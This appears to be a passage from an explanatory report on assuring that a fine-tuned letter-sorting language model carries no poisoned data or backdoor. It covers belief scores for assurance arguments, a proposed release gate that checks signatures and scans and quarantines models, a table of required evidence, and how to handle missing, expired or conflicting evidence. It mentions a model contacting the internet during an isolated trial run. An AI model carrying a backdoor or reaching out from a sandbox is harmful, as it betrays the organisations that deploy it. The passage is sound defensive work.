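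The calculated belief in a claim can depend heavily on numbers that somebody chose. In Herd and colleagues' example, each supporting link gets a belief of 0.95, which reduces belief in the top claim to 0.86 even with full belief in all the evidence supplied. The prior weight also matters, since raising it from 2 to 10 would cut the belief based on eight favourable observations from 0.80 to 0.44.

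A more basic problem is deciding which claim an observation supports. Eight clean letters are some evidence that most letters are clean, but almost no evidence that a dataset of 20,000 contains no poison. Someone who entered them as evidence that the dataset contains no poison would still get a belief of 0.80.

Guiochet and colleagues call quantification controversial but think it can help find weak points in an argument, which is its best use here. The company can vary one input at a time and see which changes the result most. If confidence in the original model matters far more than any other input, another audit of the letters would add little to overall confidence.

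### From argument to release rule

A release rule can require particular evidence without reducing the whole case to a score. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that a model must pass before an organisation trains it further or deploys it. The gate checks for signed statements tied to the model's hash. Some cover training, including the data, code, software versions and settings. Others cover the release, including the file format, any embedded code, scan results, tests and the permissions the model needs.

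1. The gate checks the file format and refuses formats that can run code when loaded.
2. It verifies any signatures and provenance records.
3. It scans the files and their software packages for malicious code.
4. For risky models, it can also use reports from security tools that watch the model run.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

In the researchers' example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model is in an unsafe format and has no signing identity, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the model then unexpectedly attempts to contact the internet during a trial run in an isolated environment, the organisation can block it.

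Tan and colleagues have not tested the gate. In their position paper, they plan to measure how many attacks it covers, how long it takes and how often it stops harmless models. Coverage is the share of attack steps at which any rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the score will mean little without the false-alarm rate. They also say that subtle backdoors may need separate tests.

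For the letter-sorter, a rule might look like this:

| Required statement | Who signs it | If it is missing | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the firm's released files | The fine-tuning firm | Block | When the firm withdraws the version or key |
| The replayed training steps matched | An outside auditor | Quarantine | If someone finds a fault in the replay software |
| The quantized copy came from those files | The company's two build teams | Repeat the quantization | If someone finds a fault in the tools |
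| This exact copy passed the tests | The company's testers | Quarantine | After three months, or when the prompt or type of letter changes |

A model that meets the rule is eligible for release, but the company still has to consider how much damage a compromise could do. At the 0.27% risk calculated earlier, the expected cost is $540 if a compromise would cost $200,000, and $13,500 if it would cost $5 million. An extra $5,000 audit could pay for itself only in the second case. It may be cheaper to limit the damage by letting the model sort letters but not approve payments. Tan and colleagues likewise recommend minimal permissions, restricted network access and central logs.

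### Missing, expired and conflicting evidence

Missing evidence leaves a claim uncertain, neither passed nor failed. Herd and colleagues' method gives such a claim an uncertainty of 1 and a disbelief of 0. If the missing item is an optional second leg of the argument, the support from the first leg is unchanged. If the item is required, the model should stay in quarantine, however good the other evidence is. Missing evidence can also be a warning, such as when a publisher that normally signs everything issues an unsigned release.

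Tan and colleagues do not discuss expired evidence. How to treat it sensibly depends on what it supports. A matching hash still identifies the same file years later, but a malware scan from last year can't cover attacks discovered since. The company should treat an expired statement as missing for any claim about the present. If the model is already running, switching it off on the expiry date may do more harm than leaving it on for a week while staff repeat the tests. The company should set that grace period in advance, because a manager facing a deadline will be tempted to extend it.

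Two pieces of evidence that seem to conflict may concern different files or claims, so that is the first thing to check. For example, a replay of training can reproduce a model exactly even if the model has a working backdoor trigger, because following the declared procedure on poisoned letters would produce both.

If two testers really disagree, averaging their results hides the conflict. Eight favourable observations from one and eight unfavourable ones from the other average to a belief of 0.40 and a disbelief of 0.40, so the company can't tell from the average who is right. Bloomfield and Littlewood show that the effect of a failure depends on the claim being made. A single test failure refutes a proof that the software has no faults of that kind, but one failure alongside 6,635 successes still supports 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Similarly,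 one misfiled letter only raises the estimated error rate, but one trigger that works every time refutes the claim that there is no backdoor.

If two checks conflict, the model should stay in quarantine until someone who ran neither check has repeated both. A replay mismatch, for example, might disappear when the auditor uses the right type of GPU. If nobody can explain the conflict, the company should reject the model or narrow its claim to what the remaining evidence supports.
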